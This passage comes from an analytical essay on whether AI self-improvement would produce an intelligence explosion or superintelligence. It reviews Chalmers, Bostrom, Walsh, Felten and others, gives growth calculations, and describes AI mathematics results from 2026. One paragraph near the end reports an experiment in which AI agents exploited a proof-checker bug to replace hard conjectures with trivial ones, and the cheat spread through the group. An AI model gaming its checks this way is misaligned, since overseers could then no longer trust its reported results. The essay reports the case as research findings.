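Chalmers also thought that software was the biggest obstacle to AI. He wrote in 2010 that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so hardware trends were a poor guide to when AI would arrive. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon explicitly declined to assume that Moore's law would continue. To refute this version, an opponent must show both that chips will stop improving and that better software and more of the existing chips would not be enough. The second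 question calls for formal models of growth on fixed hardware.

### Obstacles inside the argument

Chalmers considers three "structural obstacles" that would stop the chain even if everyone wanted it to continue. Human intelligence might already be close to the highest possible level. Higher levels might exist, but people might be unable to create anything that reaches them. Or returns might diminish, as in the halving example. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle.

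Chalmers found it hard to believe that evolution had recently reached a maximum of intelligence. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord disagreed in one of the 2012 commentaries. He argued from the theory of computation that an ordinary computer could never create a machine of a more powerful computational class, and so could never create superintelligence. Chalmers replied that superintelligence doesn't require a more powerful class. If human brains are ordinary computers, then mice, apes and Einstein all belong to the same class, and there is no reason to think Einstein was near the top of it. This seems a sufficient answer, because Chalmers defines superintelligence by the kind of difference that separates a mouse from a person.

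Chalmers is less convincing about diminishing returns. He expects a 10 per cent gain in intelligence to produce breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10 per cent. His evidence is that small differences between people lead to large differences in what they design. Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. But Turing was working when the field was new. The comparison shows that talent matters a great deal at a given stage of research, but not how much harder each success makes the next improvement. Chalmers also answers the worry that small improvements might lead to a design that no minor change can better. He says designers can make "hill-leaping" moves, in which they spot a promising design quite different from the current one and go straight to it.

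The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements may approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out, because each machine in the sequence must exceed the last by at least a fixed amount. He was right about the logic, but McDermott's worry still applies to whether machines will keep achieving that minimum gain. Chalmers needs the proportionality thesis to show that they will.

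By Chalmers's count, about seven of the 26 commentaries were wholeheartedly sceptical, and only three of those engaged with his arguments in detail. He was mildly disappointed that no one had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he thought his argument's success might largely depend on it. Later critics addressed it. Thorstad argues that Chalmers gives the thesis too little support, and the AI researcher Toby Walsh, quoted in Yampolskiy's *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), argues that the argument confuses being good at a task with being able to get better at it.

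Bales and colleagues found neither side fully convincing, but thought the thesis less outlandish than it first appears. A more intelligent system might improve design only indirectly, by giving human engineers ideas for a different system, and each step might take years of trial and error. The thesis is easier to believe if it allows for such steps, but the explosion would then be slower. At three years a step, 50 steps would take 150 years, far longer than the few decades Chalmers allows.

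Chalmers argued that even if better algorithms ran out, extra speed and extra copies might still produce something very close to superintelligence, such as a being that does in one second what the Manhattan Project did in five years with hundreds of geniuses. Each of the hundreds of minds would have to run about 158 million times faster than a person, which would require enormous hardware. Doing the same work in a day would require them to run only about 1,800 times faster.

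The value of extra copies is less clear. A reader of Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025) objected that identical copies of an AI would share blind spots, whereas each new human researcher brings different ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of an imaginary star engineer could retrain and develop their own ideas, while a company that keeps hiring people eventually has to take weaker candidates. Both points seem right and suggest that copies would be most useful when a project can be split into many different tasks.

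### What counts as a defeater

Chalmers thought a lack of motivation was most likely to prevent an intelligence explosion. People might decide not to build such machines, or the machines might decide not to build successors. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the US government would probably not block the technology, because a foreign power might then get it first. Bales and colleagues also expect competition between companies and states to make any refusal local and temporary, unless a global organisation can enforce a ban.

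Shortages also count as defeaters. Chalmers observes that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources such as energy, but he expects the foreseeable supply to last for many generations of machines. The exception for defeaters makes his conclusion harder to refute but less useful as a forecast. If a shortage of chips or electricity stopped the chain and superintelligence never arrived, Chalmers could call the shortage a defeater, and his argument would still stand.

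### Bostrom's optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, replaced the sequence of generations with a rate of growth:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort going into the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom intended the formula as a qualitative guide, since neither quantity has agreed units.

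At first, most of the effort comes from people. Bostrom's "crossover" is the moment when the system starts to contribute more than everyone else combined. From then on, any gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next. If recalcitrance stays constant and the system does all the work, its intelligence grows exponentially. It grows faster than that only if recalcitrance falls.

In Bostrom's example of falling recalcitrance, human effort doubles a system's ability every 18 months until the crossover. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, the system is a thousand times as capable within 18 months of the crossover, and the equation reaches infinity at exactly 18 months. Bostrom notes that physical limits would interrupt this growth if nothing else did so sooner. Most of the growth comes very late, since after 15.5 months the system is only ten times as capable as it was at the crossover. If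 recalcitrance stops falling at that point, growth becomes exponential and never reaches infinity, and the thousandfold gain arrives about 27 months after the crossover.

Rising recalcitrance makes a much larger difference. In the table below, the system does all the work of improving itself, and its ability initially grows at a rate that would double it in 18 months. The variable p is the growth exponent in Moravec's equation.

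| Recalcitrance as ability grows | p | Growth | Time to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion | 2 | Hyperbolic | 2.1 years |
| Stays constant | 1 | Exponential | 10 years |
| Rises with the square root | 1/2 | Slower than exponential | 39 years |
| Rises in proportion | 0 | Linear | 214 years |

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) uses the linear case to argue that there might be no intelligence explosion. The mathematics is right, but the paper wrongly says that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. Bostrom says that designers often make the easiest improvements first, and that progress could still be fast if recalcitrance rose moderately while effort rose quickly.

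Benthall also argued that a system can improve its predictions only so much by rewriting its software. Rewriting can't make exact calculations more accurate or run them faster than the hardware allows, and the system has to collect data to learn more about the world. These limits are real, but Benthall does not show that a human-level system would already be near them.

Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance around human level. Programmers might find one missing insight that lifts a system from well below human ability to far above it. A system that had read little might absorb a library in weeks. Its owners could also buy more computers, and custom chips might improve performance ten to a hundred times. The library example is now less plausible, because developers train language models on much of the internet long before the models reach human level.

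How cheaply hardware can be added depends on how much the first human-level system already uses. Bostrom calculated that a program running on a personal computer could be scaled up thousands of times for a million dollars. But he conceded that the first such system might need an expensive supercomputer, and that Moore's law might have ended by then. Partly for this reason, he did not rule out a slow rise to superintelligence, though he thought a rapid one more likely.

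## The view that superintelligence does not depend on a singularity

Some researchers expect superhuman machines but reject the singularity. These positions are consistent because the case for superintelligence requires fewer premises than the case for a singularity. If machines took a century to go from human level to superintelligence, the change would be too slow to call an explosion, but they would still end up far more capable than people.

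| Premise | Superintelligence | Intelligence explosion | Literal singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI is possible | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| There is room above the human level | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Some route leads upwards from the human level | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| AI research by AI pays for itself fast enough | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Nothing ever stops the growth | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

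The argument for superintelligence does not depend on who builds it or how long that takes. An intelligence explosion also requires that, when AIs improve AI, the gain in research ability outweighs the added difficulty of the next improvement, and that the whole process takes years rather than generations. A literal singularity requires growth that never stops, with doubling times that keep shrinking towards zero.

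So a literal singularity in intelligence would bring superintelligence with it, and so would an intelligence explosion, by definition. Neither inference works in reverse. (A literal singularity in speed alone would not produce superintelligence in Chalmers's sense.)

An objection to endless growth can rule out a literal singularity without weakening the case for superintelligence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the premises of superintelligence are all true. If they are, she gives a 40 per cent chance that AI research improves AI fast enough to cause an explosion, and, if it does, a 1 per cent chance that the growth never stops. She should then put superintelligence at 80 per cent, an explosion at 32 per cent and a literal singularity at about 0.3 per cent. If a physicist convinces her that all growth must stop somewhere,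 the last figure falls to zero and the other two do not change. They would fall only if growth had to stop near the human level, because AI could not then go far beyond it.

### Superhuman machines without a runaway

Toby Walsh argues that AI could surpass human intelligence without a singularity. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2017) defines the singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially, soon exceeding ours by orders of magnitude. This is an intelligence explosion that doesn't involve infinite growth. Walsh thinks it improbable for several reasons, including diminishing returns. But he writes that he is "not predicting that AI will fail to achieve super-human intelligence", which he expected in 30 or 40 years. He suggests that we "might just have to program much of this painfully ourselves".

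Painful programming could still produce very capable AI. If human engineers made AI 10 per cent more capable every year, with no help from the AI, a human-level system would become a hundred times as capable in 49 years. But Walsh doesn't say how far he expects machines to surpass people, and "super-human" could mean only slightly better than the best human. His concession is therefore clearer support for superhuman AI without an intelligence explosion than for superintelligence in Chalmers's sense.

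Bostrom takes an intelligence explosion seriously, but he also wanted to drop the word "singularity". He complained in *Superintelligence* that people had used it in too many senses and that it had picked up an "unholy" aura of techno-utopianism. He also places little weight on historical growth curves. Hanson had estimated that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years in the age of hunter-gatherers, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Another jump of similar size would make it double about every two weeks. Bostrom reports this pattern but says there are stronger reasons to expect a revolution in machine intelligence.

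One of his reasons is that human level is not a natural stopping place. He compares progress in AI to a train that will probably "swoosh right by" Humanville Station. Walsh agrees that human intelligence is nothing special, but concludes that there's no reason for runaway improvement to start there. The two conclusions are compatible, because AI could pass human level without its progress speeding up.

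In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence by level of ability, as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains. He treated the time needed to reach it from human-level AI as a separate question.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, each a different way to be far more capable than people. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter of his book, summarises them.

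A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes Bostrom's example of a brain emulation running at ten thousand times human speed, which would need only seconds to get through a book and a single afternoon to produce a doctoral thesis. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Such a mind might cope with the slowness of the outside world by living in a virtual one or using a very small body.

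A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together vastly outperform any existing system across many general fields. People could improve it by adding members or organising them better. It does best on work that splits into parts, and *Superintelligence 5* gives looking up a fact on the internet as an example of work that doesn't split well. Someone who works ten times as fast will find the fact in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once will be only a little quicker than one.

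A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. It need not be faster than a person.

The speed, collective and quality forms of superintelligence are good at different things, but Bostrom thinks each could eventually create the others, so in the long run they could all accomplish the same tasks. The speed and collective forms matter most to whether superintelligence depends on a singularity, because neither needs an AI that has ever improved itself. Given human-level AI, the speed form needs a much faster computer, and the collective form needs a great many ordinary computers and good organisation. Quality superintelligence needs a better design, but people could create that design.

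### Four pathways

Genewein and colleagues give a more recent version of the same case. They start from the observation that an AI is a program, which gives it advantages that no brain has:

- It can take in several books in seconds.
- More compute can speed up its thinking.
- It can hold far more in working memory and memorise large parts of the internet.
- It can move from one computer to another.
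- Its owners can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and can pause or restore the copies.
- Copies can share what they learn directly, without having to teach one another in words.

These advantages all grow with compute, while people gain much less from faster computers. The researchers therefore think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if groups of AIs are counted. They also list disadvantages, one being that analogue computation could in principle use less energy than digital.

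They then describe four pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence.

| Pathway | What would raise ability | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | More compute, bigger models and more data | How much ability the extra scale buys |
| Paradigm shift | New kinds of AI design or training | Nobody can predict breakthroughs |
| Group agency | Many AIs working together, like a company or a market | Researchers understand little about how groups develop new abilities |
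| Recursive improvement | AIs doing AI research | It could explode, fizzle out or do anything in between |

Only one of the four pathways to superintelligence is recursive improvement. The pathways can run in parallel and reinforce one another, so the future would probably involve a mix of them. But if recursive improvement stalled, the other three would remain.

Genewein and colleagues are cautious about whether more compute would be enough to make a single AI superintelligent. In theory it would, because a program could search through more possible explanations and plans, but exhaustive search quickly becomes infeasible in practice. Even the best chess engines consider only a small fraction of the possible lines of play. Today's models benefit from extra thinking time, but their performance soon levels off. The researchers conclude that making an individual AI superintelligent will also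 require new ideas.

The researchers are more confident about groups of AIs. They find it hard to argue that superintelligence would not follow if every individual AI got stuck at human level but companies could run millions or billions of them, each orders of magnitude faster. For them, the main question about scaling is whether it can continue long enough.

### Ten times a year

How long is long enough depends on how fast effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it) grows. Genewein and colleagues estimate this rate by multiplying three trends. Better hardware has given about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year for six decades. Investment in hardware has multiplied by about 2.5 each year over the last decade. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, these trends multiply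 effective compute by 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10.

Ten years of tenfold growth multiplies effective compute by 10 billion. For every AI that can run today, there could then be more copies than there are people in the world. The total depends heavily on which of the trends continue:

| What continues | Growth per year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
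| Hardware, investment and algorithms | 10 (rounded down from 11.25) | 100,000 | 10 billion |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4 (rounded down from 4.5) | 1,024 | 1 million |
| Algorithms only | 3 | 243 | 59,049 |
| Hardware only | 1.5 | 7.6 | 58 |

The top row is hard to believe for a full decade. Investment that grows 2.5 times a year grows about 9,500-fold in ten years, so 100 billion dollars a year would become roughly 950 trillion, several times the output of the world economy. Genewein and colleagues allow for this and also work out the case in which investment stops growing. The cost of a fixed piece of AI work then falls at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about 250,000 dollars in six years and just under 1,000 dollars in ten.

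A few years of steady growth could be enough to run a great many fast copies of an AI. Suppose a company builds a human-level AI and can afford to run 1,000 copies at human speed. If the number of copies it can run on the same budget grows fourfold each year, after five years it could run about a million, or perhaps 10,000 that each think a hundred times as fast as a person. In about ten weeks, a million copies would do as much work as twenty thousand experts do in ten years, which is roughly the benchmark for superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues use. The growth rate in this example never rises, and all growth could stop at the end of the fifth year.

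The example leaves out some difficulties. Human-level AI here means the level of the median person, and a million average people could not replace twenty thousand physicists. Even if the first such system is superhuman at many tasks, it might be mediocre at the ones that matter most. More advanced AIs may also need much more compute per copy, and developers may use a large share of any new compute for research. If returns diminish, tenfold annual growth in effective compute might raise ability by only the same amount each year. Any of these difficulties would slow progress without making superintelligence depend on a singularity, although a severe enough slowdown could postpone superintelligence indefinitely.

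### The fast-thinking dog

Running a mind faster or making copies of it increases the amount of thinking, but critics reply that this does not make the thinking better. They usually illustrate the point with Vinge's example of a sped-up dog. Walsh calls this the "fast thinking dog" argument and adds that a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess. He quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust" that solves every problem.

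Walsh points out that human intelligence depends on years of experience and training as well as speed. This objection applies less to AI, because faster computers also speed up training, and every copy starts with whatever the original learned. Walsh's example of a fast-thinking dog is harder to answer, because no number of dogs, at any speed, would have discovered calculus.

In a mailing-list exchange in 1997, Bostrom asked whether a human brain would become superintelligent if it ran fast enough, and whether a dog's would. He observed that any ordinary person with enough paper, time and patience can carry out the steps of any computer program. If a superintelligent mind is a program, a person could in principle work through it by hand and get the same answers, but a dog could not. Yudkowsky replied that a faster brain is more intelligent if intelligence means calculations per second, but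 not if it means what he called smartness.

Bostrom's observation is correct but gives little support to the speed form of superintelligence. If the program needs a million billion operations for each second of thought, and the person does one operation a second, one second of the program's thought would take the person about 32 million years. Even a person running a million times faster would need 32 years. Someone would also have to find the program first, which a merely fast human mind may be unable to do. A 1998 draft *FAQ* on superintelligence took the sensible middle position that a dog's brain will never equal a human one at any speed, but that the line between fast minds and better minds may not be clear-cut.

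Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5* offers another defence of speed and numbers, based on the history of science. Individual scientists have not become much more intelligent since Galileo's time, and their average IQ may have fallen as the profession grew. Science has still improved enormously, because discoveries, instruments and methods spread and accumulate. The essay therefore predicts that a self-improving AI would resemble a faster scientific community. Its example is 100,000 first-rate human minds in one robot's head, all running a hundred times faster than biological humans. This would be a "hyperhuman intellect", but it could understand only what those people could have understood given enough centuries.

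Evidence from science also suggests that adding more people helps less than it seems to. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one reader estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much, so the total number of significant advances would have hardly changed. The reader blamed organisation, because scientists cannot read or even notice most of what others produce. A physicist who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, thought instead that the easy discoveries had already been made. The first prize-winning experiment needed a flake of graphene and a few wires, but within years a publishable one needed several perfect layers stacked with great precision. The physicist also doubted that today's progress would continue with only as many scientists as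 there were in the 1700s.

Counts of famous discoveries cannot show whether the right explanation is a problem of organisation or a shortage of easy discoveries. The difference matters for AI because copies that share memories directly would suffer less from a problem of organisation but would face the same shortage of easy discoveries. Under either explanation, it would be a mistake to assume that a million copies make discoveries a million times as fast as one.

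A newer form of the dog objection is the "abstraction barrier" described by Genewein and colleagues, the hypothesis that systems which learn mainly from human writing can recombine human concepts but cannot form fundamentally new ones. They think a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the science that existed before Newton, would be highly unlikely to reach general relativity. They suggest that large groups of AIs might become superintelligent even if this barrier held back each member. That seems right for problems that existing concepts can solve, but if a problem needs a new concept, a million copies of a model would all lack it.

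The objection is therefore strongest against quality superintelligence, which can't be achieved just by adding computers. It is weaker against superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it, because the experts in their benchmark also have human-level minds.

### Is self-improvement the only quick route?

The premises can be logically separate and still depend on each other in practice. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, presents superintelligence as the product of a self-improvement loop. On this view, engineers might reach superintelligence without such a loop, but so slowly that the possibility hardly matters.

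Any developer with a human-level AI would have strong commercial reasons to use it for AI research. Genewein and colleagues think AI is already improving AI in weak loops, by helping to write research code, design chips and produce training data. A world that has superintelligence but has never used AI to improve AI is therefore very unlikely. Human researchers may also be unable to keep up the present pace of progress. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that keeping Moore's law going now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training more researchers takes years, and the number of people who could be trained is limited.

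Neither fact shows that superintelligence needs an explosion. AIs could do most of the research and only offset its rising difficulty. Progress would then continue at a constant rate, and the fourfold and tenfold calculations assume nothing more. Genewein and colleagues calculate that, with tenfold annual growth in effective compute, a developer could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after a little more than a year. They note that the figure should be somewhat lower, because part of the growth comes from extra spending. In a field as difficult as chip-making, that increase would replace several decades' growth in the number of human researchers.

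A system could become far more capable even if self-improvement were too weak to sustain exponential growth. In the calculations based on Bostrom's equation, a system whose recalcitrance rises with the square root of its ability took 39 years to become a hundred times as capable. That is too slow to be called an explosion, but soon enough that many people now alive would see the result.

So the objection is strongest against short timetables. Someone who expects superintelligence within two or three years of human-level AI is probably relying on recursive improvement, a large stock of computers ready when human-level AI arrives, or both. Expecting it within fifty years requires assuming much less. How much AI is already speeding up AI research can be measured, and the answer matters far more to the case for an intelligence explosion than to whether superintelligence is possible.

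### What AI had done by late 2026

By late 2026, AI had already produced results beyond what people had managed in some fields. Genewein and colleagues list a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the speed advantage of quantum computers, and a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. In software, AI had translated Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. It had also found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted fixes for them.

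Some of these achievements are mostly a matter of speed. In September 2026, Anthropic's AI, Claude, took 11 days to turn the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of code that a computer can check, as Udinmwen reported in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (2026). Mathematicians had expected the job to take years. But they already had the proof, and Claude's task was to spell it out in complete detail.

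The Riemann hypothesis was different, because nobody had a proof. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from a set of well-understood "trivial" cases. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that the hypothesis would give the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from its expected value.

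On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a 17-million-line proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thought this was probably more Lean code than people had ever written. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations that was stronger than OpenAI's from September.

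The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof the next day. They used four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier:

1. The statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, so Alpöge could not have worded it to suit the proof.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
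3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, by different programmers and in different programming languages, accepted it.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof is correct, but nobody understood it yet when KIberblick reported the certification in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026).

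These results show that there is room above the human level in mathematics, because people had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years. They are also evidence that AI can rise above that level without anything becoming infinite, since companies got this far mainly through larger models, more compute and better training. The dog objection is now weaker, at least in mathematics, because Claude did more than follow a known method faster, which is all it did with Fermat's theorem. Until mathematicians understand the proof, it will be hard to judge whether Claude needed new concepts or found an extremely long path through existing ones.

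General superintelligence is a much larger claim. Alpöge worked with Claude on the proof, so the AI did not choose and solve the problem alone. Genewein and colleagues describe a fairly broad consensus that AI built with present methods still lacks abilities needed even for general human-level intelligence, such as learning continually from experience.

Mathematics also suits AI unusually well. A proof checker can quickly determine whether a proof is valid, so a system can try a huge number of ideas without a laboratory or a human judge. Software is similar, because a computer can run the program and test it. But a drug trial takes years, and historians may never agree on why an empire fell. Progress in such fields could be much slower, even for a system that is superhuman at mathematics.

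Even automatic checking can fail. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread through the group, although some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The comparison of statements ruled out this kind of cheating for the Riemann proof. Most fields have no comparable test, and the researchers know of no practical benchmark for general ability above the human level. They think people who gave a superintelligence only ordinary tasks might fail to recognise it.

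## The view that runaway growth will not happen

Sceptics of the singularity mainly dispute the claim that machines improving machines would make progress ever faster. Several of them accept that AI may still surpass people. But a few of their arguments, if correct, would also mean that AI stays close to human level.

### Self-improvement that barely speeds up

Felten argued only briefly against a literal singularity, saying that he knew of no theory that predicts one. In a second post for CITP, Felten (2018) argued at greater length against an intelligence explosion, pointing out that exponential growth need not be explosive. A savings account that pays 1 per cent a year grows exponentially but never makes its owner suddenly rich. Even Moore's law, at 60 per cent a year, has not changed the nature of human existence, because people value computing power for what they can do with it, and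 each doubling adds only a little to things like health. The comparison with Moore's law is weaker than it looks, because those computers were tools, whereas Good's argument concerns machines that do the designing themselves.

Felten then asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, where exponential growth in computing power had brought only steady gains in playing strength. A machine's rate of improvement would then depend on the logarithm of its intelligence:

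rate of improvement = k × log(intelligence)

A machine's rate of improvement rises slowly with its level. In an example with invented numbers, human level is 10 units, and a machine improves itself each year by the base-10 logarithm of its level. A human-level machine then improves by 1 unit a year, a machine at 100 units by 2, and a machine at 10,000 units by only 4.

| Gain over human level | Felten's case | Constant speed (1 unit a year) | Exponential (starting at 1 unit a year) |
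|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 55 years | 90 years | 23 years |
| 100 times | 395 years | 990 years | 46 years |
| 1,000 times | 2,855 years | 9,990 years | 69 years |

After a long time T, intelligence is roughly T × log T, which grows only slightly faster than linearly. At 2,855 years, this approximation gives about 9,900 units, close to the true figure of 10,000.

Capability here grows without limit, but it does not explode. Superintelligence would still come, though self-improvement alone would take about four centuries to make a machine a hundred times as capable as people. The exact dates mean little because they depend on the units used to measure capability. If human level counted as 1 unit, its logarithm would be zero and the machine would never improve.

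Felten found it "very plausible" that machine design has strongly diminishing returns, but he did not claim to know this. He called it a question for computational complexity theory, which studies how much more computers can achieve with more resources. The plausibility of diminishing returns is enough to refute Good's word "unquestionably", but not to show that an explosion is unlikely. Felten instead put the burden of proof on those who expect one.

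### What the history of growth shows

Felten considered exponential growth only after ruling out anything faster, partly because he thought almost nothing grows faster. Christiano challenged that step in a comment on CITP, citing the rising growth rate of the human population. He wrote that world output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but that growth in almost every measure of human output has sped up over longer periods. The simplest economic models in which growth feeds on itself predict the same. He thought the useful question was whether technology still has room for growth of 10 or 100 per cent a year. At 10 per cent an economy doubles in about seven years, and at 100 per cent it doubles every year. Christiano thought most people would call a large enough rise in growth rates a singularity, even if it later stopped.

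Thorstad had a similar argument with readers of the Global Priorities Institute summary in 2024. Jaime Sevilla wrote that accelerating growth had been the norm for most of human history, and that China had grown by 10 per cent a year in the 2000s. Thorstad called the historical claim "deeply misleading". He argued that the fastest growth anyone has sustained is exponential, and that moving from a slow rate to a faster one is not the same as accelerating all the time. Ryan Greenblatt replied that this sounded very much like acceleration over a long period.

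Thorstad was right about China, since steady growth of 10 per cent is exponential. But Greenblatt and Christiano seem to be right about the longer record. Even Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts that world population may have grown hyperbolically for much of the twentieth century.

But population also illustrates why past acceleration is weak evidence about the future. In 1960, von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which continued hyperbolic growth would make the population infinite by 2026. In 2026 there are a little over eight billion people, and the United Nations projection Thorstad cites has the total levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

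### Tipping points, and learning to learn

People who expect an intelligence explosion usually think it will start once AI reaches human level. Walsh asks whether they mean the average person's level or the smartest human's ever. A common answer is that humans are special because only they can design new intelligence. Walsh considers this circular because it assumes that people are clever enough to build an AI clever enough to set off the explosion, which is what its defenders need to prove.

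In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy argues that human-level intelligence is special because the Church–Turing thesis implies that a person with unlimited time and paper could compute anything a computer can. This argument gives little support, because an ordinary laptop with unlimited memory could do the same, and nobody expects a laptop to start redesigning itself. Yampolskiy had also noted that human-level intelligence may not be enough, since people already have access to their own source code, DNA, and still don't understand how it makes them intelligent.

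A better answer to Walsh is that the tipping point that matters is Bostrom's crossover, when machines contribute more to AI research than people do. Its timing depends on how many machines there are and how fast they run, so it needn't come at any particular level of intelligence. Walsh allows that a tipping point may exist somewhere. His objection makes the start of an explosion hard to date, but gives little reason to think it won't happen.

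Walsh puts more weight on the difference between being good at a task and being able to get better at it. An AI that learns to recognise speech does not thereby improve its learning algorithm. In 2017 he wrote that deep learning had not improved itself and that people had made every advance in it through hard work. He draws a comparison with humans, who find it much easier to learn a new skill than to become better learners. Raw IQ scores have risen only slowly over the last century.

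Yampolskiy thought this was probably the strongest objection to an intelligence explosion. He replied that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at AI research, so it would improve its successor if improvement was possible. He admitted that whether it is possible remains speculation.

Walsh's distinction works well for speech recognition but badly for programming, because AI research is largely programming. His statement about deep learning is also out of date. AI now helps with AI research, but Genewein and colleagues considered these feedback loops weak, so Walsh could still object that the help is too small to cause an explosion. That objection does not apply to superintelligence, which human engineers could build without AI's help.

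### When each gain is half the last

Walsh also expects diminishing returns. An AI might improve itself infinitely many times and still stay below a fixed level. In his example, each generation improves by half as much as the one before, and the system never gets beyond doubling its intelligence. If it starts at 1 and the first gain is 0.5, its level after each generation is

1.5, 1.75, 1.875, 1.9375 …

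After n generations the total is 2 − 1/2ⁿ, which comes as close to 2 as anyone likes but never reaches it.

The limit of 2 depends on the size of the first gain, which Walsh does not give. The limit is the starting level plus twice the first gain, so a system that doubled its intelligence in the first generation would have a limit of 3. As in Chalmers's chain of machines, the limit would be far higher if the gains shrank more slowly.

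Unlike Felten's slow growth, Walsh's halving series would prevent superintelligence as well as an explosion, at least if self-improvement were the only way to increase intelligence. Yampolskiy answers that diminishing gains can also add up to infinity, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + .... That is true, but this series takes more than 12,000 terms to reach 10, which is far too slow for an explosion.

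In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the writer Ramez Naam gives one reason gains might shrink this way. Suppose the work needed to design a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, and a team of people builds an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team. The AI can do twice as much design work as the team, but that is only enough to design a successor about 40 per cent more intelligent than itself. The next two gains are 19 and 9 per cent, and no successor is ever more than twice as intelligent as the first AI.

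These figures hold only if every generation spends the same time on its design. An AI that had reached Naam's ceiling, four times the level of the original team, could double its intelligence again by working four times as long as the team did. The next doubling would take eight times as long as the team's work, and the one after that sixteen times. If later generations can take longer, Naam's assumption gives linear growth. That is far too slow for an explosion, as Naam says, but it has no ceiling and doesn't rule out superintelligence.

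### The complexity brake

In 2011, Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves proposed another kind of diminishing returns. In a passage that Walsh quotes, they argued that scientists need increasingly specialised knowledge and more complicated theories as they go deeper into a natural system. They called this the "complexity brake" and argued that it slows progress towards understanding the mind.

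*The Singularity Isn't Near* mainly disputes Kurzweil's date. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, the article argues that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. The article considers a detailed understanding unlikely by 2045. In a passage quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, it supposes that a singularity "might one day occur", but it expects this to be "a very long time coming".

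Cannon (2011) replied in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can scan and simulate systems they do not understand. Developers have since made a lot of progress without scanning or simulating brains, by training neural networks on huge amounts of data. They had no detailed theory of the brain and often little idea of how the trained networks work. These systems still fall short of general human-level AI by Genewein and colleagues' standard, but Allen and Greaves were wrong that progress required understanding "every facet of the human brain".

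A complexity brake might still slow AI research. Walsh suggests that even exponential improvement in AI may not be enough if the problems blocking further progress get harder even faster. He mentions that some people see theoretical physics running into such a brake. If AI research did too, progress could slow at any level, including one not far above human level. So far, this has not been shown to be happening in AI.

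### Limits and unsolvable problems

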